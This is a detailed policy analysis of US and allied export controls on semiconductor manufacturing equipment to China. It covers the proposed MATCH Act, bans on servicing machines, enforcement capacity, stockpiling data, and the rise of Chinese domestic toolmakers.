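A countrywide control is easier to apply than an end-use control because the seller needs to know only where the machine is going, and a buyer gains nothing by lying about its plans. An end-use control lets toolmakers keep supplying fabs that make chips for cars and appliances, but it works only if the seller can find out what the buyer makes in each building and the buyer doesn't later change what it makes there.

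Machines can also move after delivery. One commenter told BIS that Chinese foundries might resell single machines, or a whole production line, to companies that make military products. BIS replied that such a transfer already requires a US license, that toolmakers usually have staff at the fab, and that Chinese import certificates help officials trace some machines. But the license requirement deters little if nobody sees the machine leave. American toolmakers are not allowed to service machines in China's advanced fabs, according to ChinaTalk, so they have fewer staff to notice an unauthorized machine in the fabs where it matters most.

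Several of the warning signs that BIS published in December 2024 describe ways around an end-use control. In one, an older fab orders equipment designed for advanced chips. In another, a distributor with no factory orders a machine that the supplier would normally install for the user. In a third, a customer asks for service on a machine that someone has modified for more advanced work. A careful seller can catch some of these cases, but it loses a sale when it does.

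Critics of wider controls argue that they cost American firms revenue and push Chinese fabs toward other suppliers. That objection is strong when another country sells an equivalent machine, and BIS partly accepts it. For footnote 5 firms, BIS generally reviews license applications case by case when a foreign tool that needs no US license does the same job. CSIS adds that the more the United States cuts these exports, the less leverage it keeps, because China will build replacements. But China was already funding domestic toolmakers in response to the narrower controls. A wider control may speed up that existing effort by giving more Chinese fabs a reason to buy from them.

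The two sides disagree less about tools that only advanced fabs need. A countrywide ban on those tools has little effect on older fabs, which would not buy them anyway. The harder cases are tools that both kinds of fab use, especially immersion DUV scanners. The same scanner can print a 28 nm chip with few repeated exposures or a 7 nm chip with many, and the seller cannot tell from the order form which one the buyer plans to make.

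A countrywide control looks more likely to work for these scanners, because very few companies make them and China would struggle to replace them. The case is weaker for etching and deposition tools, where ChinaTalk judges that Chinese versions are already at or near the level needed for advanced chips. A countrywide ban on those tools would deny China less, and toolmakers would lose many ordinary customers. In either case, the other supplier countries would have to take part. The MATCH Act would press allies to match American controls.

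## Dutch and Japanese controls and the US MATCH Act

In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a license to export an EUV machine to China. The buyer was reportedly SMIC, and the price about $150 million. American officials wanted to stop the sale, but US law did not cover it because controlled US parts made up less than 25 percent of the machine's value, so they pressured the Dutch government, Reuters reported in January 2020. When Prime Minister Mark Rutte visited the White House in July 2019, officials gave him an intelligence report on the possible consequences of China obtaining the technology. The license had expired a few weeks earlier, and the Dutch government did not renew it. ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China.

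The Dutch needed no new rule to restrict exports of EUV scanners because these were already on the Wassenaar Arrangement's list, and every export required a license. Immersion DUV scanners were not listed, so ASML could sell them to Chinese fabs without a license until 2023.

### The Dutch and Japanese lists

The United States imposed export controls alone in October 2022, then spent the winter persuading the Netherlands and Japan to follow. The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023 but never published its terms. The Netherlands and Japan issued their own rules over the following months.

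| In force | Country | What began to need a license |
|---|---|---|
| July 23, 2023 | Japan | 23 kinds of equipment for deposition, etching, cleaning, annealing, lithography and inspection |
| September 1, 2023 | Netherlands | Immersion scanners from the NXT:2000i onward, some atomic layer deposition and epitaxy tools, EUV pellicles |
| September 7, 2024 | Netherlands | Two older immersion scanners, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i |
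| April 1, 2025 | Netherlands | Some measuring and inspection equipment |

Neither government named China in its controls. The Dutch regulation applies to exports to any country outside the European Union. Japan's applies to all destinations, but exporters can use a simpler procedure for 42 countries and regions, which do not include China. Eleven of the 23 items on Japan's list are deposition tools. The list also includes machines that inspect EUV masks and machines that coat wafers with EUV resist and develop it, two classes that Japanese companies dominate.

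The first Dutch controls on immersion scanners set the threshold at an overlay of 1.5 nanometers. ASML's NXT:2000i, at 1.4, needed an export license, and the NXT:1980i, at 1.6, did not. Both have the same numerical aperture and print equally fine lines in one exposure. The difference in overlay matters for multiple patterning, but a fab can use either scanner for it given enough time.

The United States closed that gap itself in October 2023 by applying its export controls to scanners with any American parts, unless they came from a country that had its own controls on them. The Dutch government added the two older models to its control list in September 2024, and ASML then applied to it for export licenses instead of to the United States. ASML called this a technical change, but the Dutch government saw it as a way to take back licensing decisions from the United States.

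### Where the allied rules stop

The three countries now control many of the same machines, but the Dutch and Japanese rules depend mainly on what a machine can do. The American rules also depend on who is buying it and what the buyer makes. A Japanese company can usually sell a tool that falls below Japan's thresholds to a fab on the US Entity List, while an American company needs a license to sell that fab a similar tool. The United States also limits what its citizens may do for advanced Chinese fabs, and neither the Netherlands nor Japan has a similar rule.

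Licensing policy also differs. BIS presumes denial for advanced Chinese-owned fabs, whereas the Dutch government decides case by case, so two countries that control the same machine can approve very different numbers of exports. Outsiders cannot easily measure this difference because governments rarely publish individual licensing decisions.

### How the MATCH Act would choose its machines

Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington State, introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), or MATCH Act, on April 2, 2026, with ten cosponsors from both parties. Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, led a companion bill (U.S. Senate, 2026), dated April 13. The two bills have almost the same structure, but the Senate bill defines its central test more precisely.

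The MATCH Act would require the Commerce and State Departments to list "covered" equipment within 60 days of enactment and every year after that. A tool would belong on the list if the departments found that no "country of concern" makes it in sufficient volumes and with capabilities comparable to the market leader's product. China is the relevant country of concern for chipmaking tools.

Under the Senate bill, volumes are sufficient if they could meet 75 percent of current demand from all the countries of concern. The departments would judge the Chinese tool's capabilities comparable if a chipmaker based outside those countries would prefer it for high-volume production or have no preference, taking into account cost, throughput, reliability, precision and other relevant factors.

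A Chinese product has to meet both conditions to keep its class off the list. That is demanding even for polishing machines, where Chinese firms gained ground unusually fast and had almost 11 percent of world sales in 2023. If Chinese fabs bought a third of the world's polishing machines and Chinese makers sold only to them, domestic machines met about a third of China's demand, less than half of what the test requires.

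The second condition may be even harder to meet. A fab outside China has reasons unrelated to quality to avoid a Chinese tool, such as the work of requalifying a step or the fear of future sanctions, so a machine could meet SMIC's needs and still not satisfy the condition. The test also doesn't depend on how many allied companies make the tool, so it can cover equipment that is a chokepoint only if several governments act together.

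Both bills make the comparison "as of the date of the enactment". Read literally, this means that if a Chinese machine caught up in 2029, its class would stay on the list, even though the departments would review the list every year. This may be a drafting mistake. If it isn't, the controls could remain in place after the advantage that justified them is gone.

Some equipment would be covered from the start:

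- everything that already needs a US license for any destination in China;
- all immersion DUV scanners;
- tools that etch and fill the vertical connections in stacked chips, tools that etch at very low temperatures, and tools that deposit cobalt;
- the tools BIS put under narrower controls in December 2024, unless the departments find that they fail the test.

The House bill adds a presumption that two more categories on the Commerce Control List are covered. It also includes immersion scanners "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics", so the thresholds that separate one ASML model from another would no longer matter.

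### The deadline and what follows it

American diplomats would start asking allies for matching controls as soon as the bill became law. They would seek countrywide controls on the covered machines and license requirements for anything going to certain Chinese facilities, with a policy of refusing those licenses. The Senate bill recommends "positive incentives" to win agreement but does not provide any.

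The departments would have 150 days to certify whether each ally had complied. They could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if the ally was taking "concrete, verifiable steps" and the secretaries of defense and energy agreed. If the law were signed at the end of December 2026, the deadline would fall at the end of May 2027, or the end of August with the full extension.

A willing government could meet the deadline. Japan took 114 days from announcing its 2023 control list to enforcing it, and the Netherlands took 177. But both had already agreed on what to control, which had taken longer.

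If an ally did not comply, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to that country's companies. It could do this by claiming authority over the finished machine. The bills cover any foreign product that contains any American content, or a chip presumed to come from a fab that uses American tools. The Dutch and Japanese exemption from the foreign direct product rule would lose most of its value.

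Commerce could also act indirectly by restricting parts. ASML's subsidiary Cymer makes lasers for DUV scanners as well as the EUV light source. A US rule could forbid Cymer to supply lasers for any scanner bound for China, without the government having to decide whether the scanner itself was American. A rewritten House bill, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), lists components to review, including DUV light sources, optics, lasers and the electrostatic chucks that hold a wafer in place.

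The Commerce Department could lift its controls once an ally adopted ones with "the same practical effect", but it would have to restore them within 60 days of a finding that the ally had weakened its own. Under the rewritten version of the bill, lenient licensing alone could count as weakening. The Dutch government would still issue its own licenses, but the US would review whether it was refusing enough of them.

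### Servicing and foreign-owned fabs

The bills would require a license to service equipment at "covered" Chinese facilities, and both, as introduced, called for denying such licenses. Servicing includes installation, repair, software updates, training, remote advice and the "transfer of industry best practices for maintenance". Because the rule would apply to machines that ASML sold legally years ago, it could affect China's existing chip production, whereas a sales ban affects only future capacity.

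Covered facilities include Chinese-owned fabs that make advanced chips. They also include every facility, whatever it produces, of SMIC, Hua Hong, Huawei, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, and any Chinese maker of chipmaking tools. Both bills also cover these companies' affiliates and their partners in joint ventures, joint research or any "similar type of arrangement".

Read literally, that last phrase might turn STMicroelectronics' own fabs in Europe into covered facilities, because the European chipmaker has an agreement with Hua Hong to make microcontrollers in China. Congress presumably does not intend this, and officials would probably interpret the phrase narrowly, but a toolmaker's lawyers would have to consider the literal reading.

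A fab in China would be exempt from the countrywide controls if it existed on the day of enactment and a company from outside the countries of concern still owned and operated it. The fabs that Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC run in China all meet these conditions. A new Samsung fab would not qualify, and an existing one would lose its exemption if Samsung sold it to a Chinese buyer. The three companies would still need their annual licenses, because the Senate bill leaves Commerce's other export powers intact.

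### From April to the defense bill

Baumgartner's rewritten bill, which went to the House Foreign Affairs Committee in April, gave allies more time, setting the deadline at 240 days with a single extension of up to 60 days. It also replaced the policy of denial with a presumption of denial, which leaves some room for exceptions. The rewrite added two protections for American companies. Commerce could not use the extension in a way that harmed their technology leadership over allied competitors, and the bill would not require US controls that allied controls did not match in practice.

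By mid-July the committee had approved versions of the MATCH Act and two bills about AI chips, with support from both parties. Senators planned to attach all three to the annual defense bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office. Congress passes a defense bill nearly every year, so it can carry measures that might never get their own vote. But in 2026 Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's version because of the war in Iran, and the House passed its own by only 216 votes to 212 (Lee, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, July 22, 2026).

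Later in the year, the chip measures gained support from a scandal at Nvidia, unrelated to chipmaking machines, that drew attention to the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed. On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate committee that had received the MATCH Act, backed the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). In an indictment unsealed on December 8, US prosecutors alleged that a businessman working on Megaspeed's behalf had conspired to divert servers with Nvidia chips to China.

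On December 8, a senior House Republican released the text of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which included the MATCH Act. The Senate's draft has identical language on export controls, according to *Jetten says Europe must decide ‘our own economic future’ on MATCH Act* (Stan, 2026). The table compares the main terms of the four versions.

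| | House bill, April 2 | Senate bill, April 13 | House rewrite, April | Defense bill, December 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to match | 150 days | 150 days | 240 days | 150 days |
| Servicing covered fabs | License, policy of denial | License, policy of denial | License, presumption of denial | License |
| Expiry | After five years | None | After five years | After five years |

The defense bill also exempts foreign-owned fabs in China. Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, told Reuters that this version is softer than the original. He said it would still ban the use of US technology in exports of several critical tools that companies are currently allowed to sell to China (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). The deadline and expiry date match those in the first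 House bill, so the softening is probably in the list of tools or in how strictly officials must judge license applications. "Several" tools sounds much narrower than the April list.

As of December 9, neither chamber had voted on this text. The House could vote within days, and the president would then have to sign it. If it becomes law, the administration will have less to offer in trade talks with Beijing, because BIS cannot suspend an act of Congress the way it suspended its own Affiliates Rule.

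### The case for the act

The sponsors mainly argue that China exploits differences in export controls between fabs and between countries. Lawmakers cited in Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* say a Chinese chipmaker can buy machines for an older plant and later move them to an advanced one. FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group, adds that Chinese buyers use front companies to avoid restrictions on named companies. Neither tactic would help under countrywide controls, which would apply to every plant and company in China.

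FDD Action also argues that American toolmakers face tougher rules than their Dutch and Japanese competitors. This is true for sales to listed fabs, where Tokyo Electron can sometimes win an order that Lam Research has to refuse. But the bills as introduced would also tighten controls on US-made equipment by the same 150-day deadline, whether or not the allies had agreed. Lam and Applied Materials would be certain to lose Chinese customers, while their foreign competitors would only be likely to. The protections in the House rewrite seem intended to address that risk.

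The House bill names ten Chinese toolmakers and five chip companies, and both bills cover any Chinese toolmaker's facilities. The sponsors therefore want to stop China from building its own machines as well as from buying foreign ones. An American or allied firm that sells pumps or power supplies to a Chinese maker of etching machines could lose all of that business.

### The objections in Europe and Asia

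Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the act "extremely ill-advised and, furthermore, unnecessary", because rules and agreements already exist, according to ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026). Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament in November that the act went "way too far", and flew to Washington on December 9 to lobby against it.

The weaker of Jetten's two objections is that the MATCH Act is unnecessary. The existing rules keep EUV out of China, but they allow the Dutch government to license older immersion scanners for Chinese fabs, and SMIC reportedly made 7 nm chips with DUV machines. Someone who finds that outcome tolerable may consider the rules sufficient, but the act's sponsors clearly do not.

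Jetten's argument about who decides is stronger. The Dutch government has repeatedly adopted controls that the United States wanted, each time choosing their scope and issuing the licenses itself. Under the act, it would have to adopt an American list by an American deadline, or the United States would apply its own law to Dutch companies. The European Union's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, raised concerns after a meeting of EU trade ministers. The Star's *EU backs Netherlands in fight over US curbs on ASML's China business* (2026) sums up the European position as "agreed not imposed".

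ASML told Dutch members of parliament that the curbs could backfire and provoke Chinese retaliation. The company's direct losses may be modest. The research firm Morningstar estimated that €5 billion to €7 billion of sales in China were at risk, or 11 to 16 percent of the sales ASML expects for 2026, but said ASML could sell most of those machines elsewhere. That seems right for now, because demand exceeds ASML's planned supply for the next two years. Finding other buyers would be harder in a slump, when Chinese orders have helped ASML most.

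Retaliation is harder to dismiss, because it could hit companies that have nothing to do with chipmaking equipment, as the Nexperia dispute did. It is also a concern in Japan. Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that Chinese officials had threatened to retaliate economically if Japan restricted chipmaking equipment further, and that Toyota had privately warned the Japanese government that China might cut off critical minerals.

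Japan also has more kinds of equipment at stake than the Netherlands. Tokyo Electron sells cryogenic etching tools, which both bills name, Nikon makes immersion scanners, and several Japanese companies supply parts to Chinese toolmakers. Most of these firms have a much smaller backlog of orders from outside China than ASML does, so they would find Chinese customers harder to replace.

Beijing objects to the whole approach. In July, Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, said supply chains had grown out of "the law of the market" and the choices of businesses, and that damaging them "serves no one's interest" (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). This appeal to the market is hard to take at face value because the Chinese government subsidizes its own toolmakers and restricts exports of minerals. Opponents of the act in several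 countries also argue that wider curbs would speed up the development of Chinese substitutes.

### The Soviet pipeline dispute

The United States has tried before to control allied companies' exports over their governments' objections. The 1982 dispute over the Siberian gas pipeline is the precedent lawyers know best, and opponents of extraterritorial controls cite it as a warning.

After Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, President Ronald Reagan barred American companies from selling oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. In June 1982 he extended the ban to their foreign subsidiaries and to foreign companies that used American technology under license. The ban covered contracts that European manufacturers had already signed to build turbines for a Soviet gas pipeline, because the turbines used rotors designed by General Electric.

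Britain and France ordered their companies to deliver anyway, and the United States punished several of them by cutting off their access to American goods. In September a court in The Hague ordered Sensor Nederland, a Dutch subsidiary of an American company, to deliver seismic equipment meant for the Soviet Union. The court held that international law gave the United States no jurisdiction over the sale. Reagan lifted the sanctions in November, citing an understanding with the allies on trade with the East. The pipeline was carrying gas to Western Europe by 1984.

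The legal dispute is much the same today. The MATCH Act would also claim authority over allied firms because their products contain American technology, and its limits on servicing would disrupt commitments those firms have already made to customers. A Dutch court might well reason as one did in 1982.

The United States is in a stronger position now than it was in 1982. European governments then wanted the pipeline for its gas and jobs, while the Dutch and Japanese governments already accept that China should not have the best chipmaking machines. The turbine makers could also finish much of their work with parts and designs they already had. ASML needs a steady supply of light sources from San Diego, so a Dutch order to keep exporting would have little effect if the United States blocked their shipment.

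A more recent case suggests the opposite. In 2020 the United States used the foreign direct product rule to stop foreign foundries from making Huawei's chips with American tools. TSMC complied, even though it lost one of its largest customers. Taiwan's government did not order it to defy the rule, and the Dutch government seems very unlikely to give ASML such an order now.

Reagan could also end his sanctions whenever he liked, but a president could not repeal the MATCH Act. The president could, however, certify that Dutch and Japanese controls have "the same practical effect", a phrase vague enough to cover a compromise. For example, the Netherlands might refuse licenses for more immersion scanners under its own regulation, and Washington might accept that instead of a full countrywide ban. This would resemble the Dutch move in 2024, when the Netherlands added two more scanners to its control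 list and regained the power to decide on their licenses.

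## Servicing, spare parts and enforcement

Chinese fabs already own several hundred DUV scanners, which they would keep under a ban on new sales. But chipmaking machines need parts, repairs and adjustment for as long as they run, usually from the company that sold them. The MATCH Act would therefore restrict servicing as well as sales.

### What service engineers do

ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time engineers at their customers' fabs to calibrate machines, replace worn parts and try to prevent breakdowns, according to ChinaTalk. A fab that runs day and night loses money whenever a machine stops. Immersion scanners also need specialized maintenance about every six months, according to *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a think tank report from the American Enterprise Institute that argues for tighter controls.

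Parts wear out at very different rates. A DUV scanner gets its light from an excimer laser, which fires electric discharges through a gas containing fluorine. The discharges use up the gas and erode the electrodes, so engineers have to refill the laser regularly and eventually replace its main parts. The scanner's lenses last much longer, although years of ultraviolet light change the glass. In an etcher, the plasma that cuts the wafer also wears away the chamber around it, so fabs treat the rings and linings inside as consumables.

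Scanners also drift out of adjustment, and the maker's software measures and corrects the errors. Drift affects advanced chips first. If a scanner's overlay error grew from 1.5 to 3 nanometers, the fab could probably still make 28 nm chips, but at the 7 nm node that error alone would use up to a third of the total error allowed in edge placement. The United States restricted software upgrades that make older scanners better at multiple patterning, but Chinese engineers have reportedly written their own, according to the American Enterprise Institute.

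Service and upgrades made up 28 percent of ASML's sales in the third quarter of 2026. The company expects about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue to come from China, according to Faisal (2026), in *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*. If Chinese customers spend the same share on service and upgrades as others, servicing them brings in 5 or 6 percent of ASML's revenue, or roughly €2.5 billion a year. ChinaTalk says servicing machines in China provides up to 25 percent of a toolmaker's income. That can't be right for ASML, because it exceeds the share the company expects from all its business in China, but it is plausible as a figure for service worldwide. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk from a ban on both selling and servicing at up to $9 billion.

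### If the engineers left

ChinaTalk reports that some experts think the machines in China's advanced fabs would all stop working within a year without engineers from ASML and Tokyo Electron. In testimony to a House subcommittee, *Protecting the Foundation*, McGuire (2025) also doubts that China could keep its DUV scanners running without ASML, but makes the milder prediction that a service ban would cause China's advanced production to "degrade".

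ASML and Tokyo Electron hire most of their field engineers in China locally, and toolmakers often use local subcontractors. ChinaTalk argues that if the companies left, the same people could keep fixing the same machines for a higher salary. ASML also sends some specialists from the Netherlands, who would be harder to replace.

Under a service ban, Chinese chipmakers would find it harder to replace parts than service staff. The machines' lasers come mainly from Cymer and the Japanese company Gigaphoton, and it is unclear whether either could still deliver them. A Chinese company, Beijing RSLaser, might supply replacements, and unauthorized vendors sell copies of many other parts. However, no Chinese company is known to make lenses as good as Zeiss's. Lenses rarely need replacing, so a lack of new ones would disable a few machines at first and more over the years.

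American toolmakers provided a partial test of this when they stopped all maintenance, both on site and remote, at China's advanced fabs after the October 2022 rules. Three years later SMIC South, which has China's largest 7 nm line, was still running, and McGuire says it had continued to expand and improve its yields. It needed etching, deposition and inspection tools to do so, and American firms lead in all three. SMIC must have kept its American machines running without their makers' help or found substitutes. Either possibility is evidence against a collapse within a year.

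The conditions that limited the damage when American firms left China's advanced fabs would help less with scanners. Tokyo Electron and ASML stayed, and Tokyo Electron could replace some of the American machines. The American firms also kept working at older Chinese fabs, so experienced people and spare parts remained in the country. If ASML withdrew, no other company could replace its most capable immersion scanners. Even then, production seems more likely to decline gradually than to stop suddenly, and 7 nm production would suffer well before 28 nm.

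Supporters of a service ban believe that BIS could impose one without waiting for Congress. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, argues that the legal basis is clear because advanced Chinese fabs have probably obtained equipment in violation of US controls. McGuire relies on an existing US rule against servicing goods involved in a violation. But BIS normally proves violations for particular shipments. To ban servicing on the basis of probable violations, it would have to presume a violation for a whole fab, then enforce that presumption against Dutch and Japanese engineers.

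### Buying before the rules change

Chinese fabs bought many more scanners as the controls tightened. The table shows China's share of the machines ASML sold, by number. The figures come from *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party.

| Type of machine | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 26% | 45% | 70% |
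| Dry lithography | 36% | 52% | 64% |
| All lithography | 29% | 44% | 59% |

China bought about 90 immersion scanners in 2024, up from 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022, according to McGuire. In 2024, after the first Dutch controls, Chinese orders for the newer models fell to zero, while orders for the older NXT:1980i, which the Dutch did not restrict until that September, nearly tripled. The American Enterprise Institute says the delay in allied controls created a two-year window for stockpiling.

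Not all of China's equipment purchases were stockpiling. Its purchases from the five largest toolmakers, including services, rose by 66 percent between 2022 and 2024, to $38 billion, and its share of their revenue rose from about 25 to 39 percent. Those figures imply that Chinese purchases grew by about $15 billion while sales to other customers fell by about $9 billion. Part of China's rising share therefore reflects weak demand elsewhere, which left toolmakers with more machines to sell. Many of the scanners were also put to use immediately in fabs that make older chips, though their owners could later switch some of them to finer patterns.

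The size of the fleet matters for the argument about servicing. Huawei's target for 2026 is 1.6 million processor dies for AI accelerators, according to the American Enterprise Institute. Suppose each wafer yields 20 good dies and needs 110 exposures, and each scanner manages 1.2 million exposures a year, half the institute's theoretical maximum. The number of scanners needed is then

(1,600,000 / 20) × 110 / 1,200,000 ≈ 7

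With only five good dies per wafer, it would be about 29. Either number is a small part of a fleet of several hundred, so Chinese fabs could strip many scanners for parts before they ran short of machines for AI processors. This would be harder if only the best-maintained scanners were accurate enough for 7 nm work. (The institute estimates that 90 scanners could support several million 7 nm wafers a year. That looks high, since on these assumptions they could process about 1 million, or 2 million if they never stopped.)

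### What the House committee found

The Select Committee spent 11 months on its investigation. It asked Applied Materials, ASML, KLA, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron for figures on their sales to China in their fiscal years 2022 to 2024 and part of 2025, and all five cooperated. Together they have 80 to 85 percent of the equipment market. The committee accepted the figures as accurate and did not look for violations of the law.

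It called a Chinese company "restricted" if the company, or a known parent or affiliate, was on any of three US lists: the Entity List, a Treasury list that limits investment, and a Pentagon list of military companies. Selling to a restricted company is often legal and doesn't always require a license. Five such companies, including SMIC's Beijing subsidiary and the memory maker YMTC, were among every toolmaker's 30 largest Chinese customers. State-owned companies provided 69 percent of the toolmakers' Chinese revenue in 2024.

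The committee's main complaint was that American firms had cut their sales to restricted companies while their foreign competitors increased theirs. In 2024 the three American firms together sold $786 million of equipment to companies that were already restricted, 56 percent less than in 2022. Tokyo Electron sold $1.23 billion and ASML $2.98 billion, and their combined sales to such companies had more than tripled.

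The gap nearly disappears if the count includes companies that the United States restricted later:

| Share of worldwide revenue in 2024 | Two US toolmakers | ASML and Tokyo Electron |
|---|---|---|
| From customers already restricted when they bought | 2% | 9% |
| From customers restricted by February 2025 | 20% | 19% |

Much of the equipment therefore reached these fabs before the United States listed them. Lam is the clearest example from the House Select Committee on the CCP. Its sales to already restricted companies fell by about $900 million in 2024, but its total sales to companies restricted by February 2025 rose from $1.7 billion to $3.7 billion. The committee suspects that Lam redirected sales to substitutes for its old customers. Lam may simply have been filling orders from new fabs, but either way the machines reached Huawei's network of suppliers.

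BIS approved 149 of the 262 licenses that two toolmakers applied for between 2021 and 2024 to supply SMIC and its affiliates, and it denied 27. Most of the other applications were still pending or had been returned without a decision. BIS was following its 2020 policy on SMIC, which presumed denial only for equipment uniquely required at 10 nm and below.

The sales figures are the most reliable part of the report because they come from the companies. They show who bought the machines but not which chips the machines made, so they don't show how much of the $38 billion went into advanced production. The committee nevertheless recommended countrywide controls on every tool that can process 300-millimeter wafers, which would also cover most of the equipment for older chips.

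### Penalties and the capacity to enforce

BIS (2026) announced in February that Applied Materials would pay about $252 million for illegally exporting ion implanters. The customer was SMIC, according to the law firm Fenwick's summary, *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026). After the United States added SMIC to the Entity List in 2020, Applied Materials shipped implanters to its Korean subsidiary for assembly and then on to China 56 times in 2021 and 2022 without the required licenses. The company also agreed to audits of its compliance program, and the employees and executives responsible no longer work there.

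The penalty was the second largest in BIS's history and the most the law allowed, at twice the value of the goods. If a sale earns a profit of 30 percent, the expected fine exceeds the profit only if the chance of getting caught is above 15 percent. The threshold for deterrence is probably lower, because companies also care about their reputations and managers about their jobs. But the fine came four or five years after the shipments and did not remove the implanters from SMIC's fabs.

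The chance of detection depends partly on BIS's resources. In March 2025, the White House budget office withheld $20 million that Congress had set aside for BIS, according to Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*. Senators from both parties objected. The money was 10.5 percent of the bureau's budget, which implies a total of about $190 million, less than the fine on Applied Materials. BIS must enforce controls on every kind of product and destination with that budget.

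BIS needs more than money. McGuire says it also needs more technical experts, freedom to hire them quickly and better access to classified computer systems. The House Select Committee on the CCP wants more lawyers and enforcement staff, and rewards for insiders who report violations, including people in China. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* reports that penalties are rising while government training and outreach for exporters have slowed. That combination may frighten careful companies more than it helps them, since sellers do much of the work of checking Chinese customers.

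### Which fab makes the advanced chips

Even a well-staffed agency would struggle to tell some Chinese fabs apart from the outside. McGuire lists Huawei-linked fabs that are not on the Entity List but stand across the street from fabs that are. SMIC describes its newer sites in Beijing, Shanghai and Tianjin as 28 nm fabs, but McGuire says, without giving the evidence in the testimony, that evidence suggests they are working on much more advanced chips.

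Service engineers working inside fabs could identify those that use multiple patterning by the extra etching and deposition tools it needs, but a service ban would remove ASML's staff from these fabs. The Select Committee proposes letting BIS license some servicing where it protects the integrity of a controlled machine.

The committee also wants toolmakers to inspect their customers' fabs regularly and to build location tracking into suitable machines. Tracking would show if a buyer had resold or moved a machine. It would not help if the machine stayed at the declared address but the fab began making chips with finer features, or if the buyer was a front company.

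### Parts for Chinese toolmakers

Controls on finished machines leave China free to build its own with foreign parts. Toolmakers often buy half or more of their components from other companies, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. The United States has put most Chinese toolmakers on the Entity List, which restricts their purchases of American components. The Netherlands and Japan have no such rule. Many tools can take components from several vendors, so Chinese toolmakers can often replace an American part with a Japanese one, McGuire says.

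Medill on the Hill's *House committee warns export control loopholes are accelerating China's chipmaking* (2025) reports that Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation called these inputs "the machines that make the machines" at the November 2025 hearing where McGuire testified, and said the United States had failed to deny them to China. A group of lawmakers has since urged the administration to press allies for countrywide controls on every component China can't make itself, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. lawmakers demand sales ban on chipmaking tools to China*. If allies refused, the lawmakers wanted the United States to consider blocking American components from machines bound for China.

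The committee argues that component controls would force Chinese toolmakers to develop their own pumps, power supplies and lenses before they had a machine to sell. If they can buy these parts abroad, they can sell a working machine now and replace the foreign parts one at a time. The committee adds that Chinese toolmakers may already have as much state money as they can usefully spend, so tighter controls would not speed them up.

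That last point is weaker than it looks, because toolmakers need more than money. The committee itself says they cannot succeed without customers and feedback from working fabs. A broad ban would give Chinese component makers both, since every domestic toolmaker would have to buy from them. *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* (Reinsch, 2024) raises the same objection to American controls on finished machines. If Japan matched the controls, Chinese toolmakers could not switch to Japanese parts, but Chinese component makers would still gain their business.

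Enforcement is also harder for components than for machines. A scanner is huge and has few possible buyers, whereas many vacuum pumps and valves are small, have uses in other industries and are sold through distributors. The American Enterprise Institute proposes controlling whole machines first and components later, because assembling a scanner from separately bought parts is far slower than buying one.

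The best candidates for control are the few components that are hard to copy and come from one or two companies. Precision optics are an example, and Zeiss lenses have reportedly turned up in a Chinese machine. A common pump is a poor candidate because a ban would cost its makers sales and delay a Chinese toolmaker only until it found another supplier.

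## China's own chipmaking tools

Chinese fabs buy a growing share of their etching, deposition and polishing machines from Chinese companies, but they still depend on foreign suppliers for lithography. The first Chinese immersion DUV scanners are in trials, and China's only known EUV scanner is a prototype that had not produced a working chip by December 2025.

### Shares of the world market and of China's own

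CSET compares Chinese toolmakers' share of worldwide sales in 2019 and 2024. Yole Group's *Mainland China Semiconductor Equipment Industry 2026* estimates localization rates for 2025, meaning the share of China's equipment purchases that went to Chinese suppliers.

| Class of machine | Chinese share of world sales, 2019 to 2024 | Localization rate in China, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Polishing | up 8 points | over 30% (with wafer thinning) |
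| Etching and cleaning | under 3% to almost 9% | over 30% |
| Deposition | 2% to 7% | over 30% |
| Ion implantation | – | about 12% |
| Resist tracks | – | about 12% |
| Inspection and measurement | – | about 12% |
| Lithography | almost unchanged | under 5% |

Yole's percentages are higher mainly because they leave out the rest of the world. Yole puts China's equipment market at $46.7 billion in 2025, up from $30.0 billion in 2021. That is about 34 percent of the world total that TechInsights gives. If Chinese toolmakers sold only at home, then

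share of world sales = localization rate × China's share of world purchases

and a localization rate of 30 percent would mean about 10 percent of world sales. CSET's figure for etching and cleaning is close to that. For deposition, CSET's 7 percent would imply a localization rate of only about 20 percent. Either Chinese deposition sales grew quickly in 2025, or the two organizations group the machines differently.

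Both measures are in money, so neither shows which chips the machines make. Yole says the gains are mostly in equipment for older nodes and specialty chips. CSET's breakdown of deposition is consistent with that, since Chinese firms' share of chemical vapor deposition rose from about 1 percent to 7 percent, but they gained no share in atomic layer deposition, which gate-all-around transistors need. ChinaTalk judges Chinese etching and deposition tools to be at or near the advanced level, which may therefore be true for many steps but not for the hardest ones.

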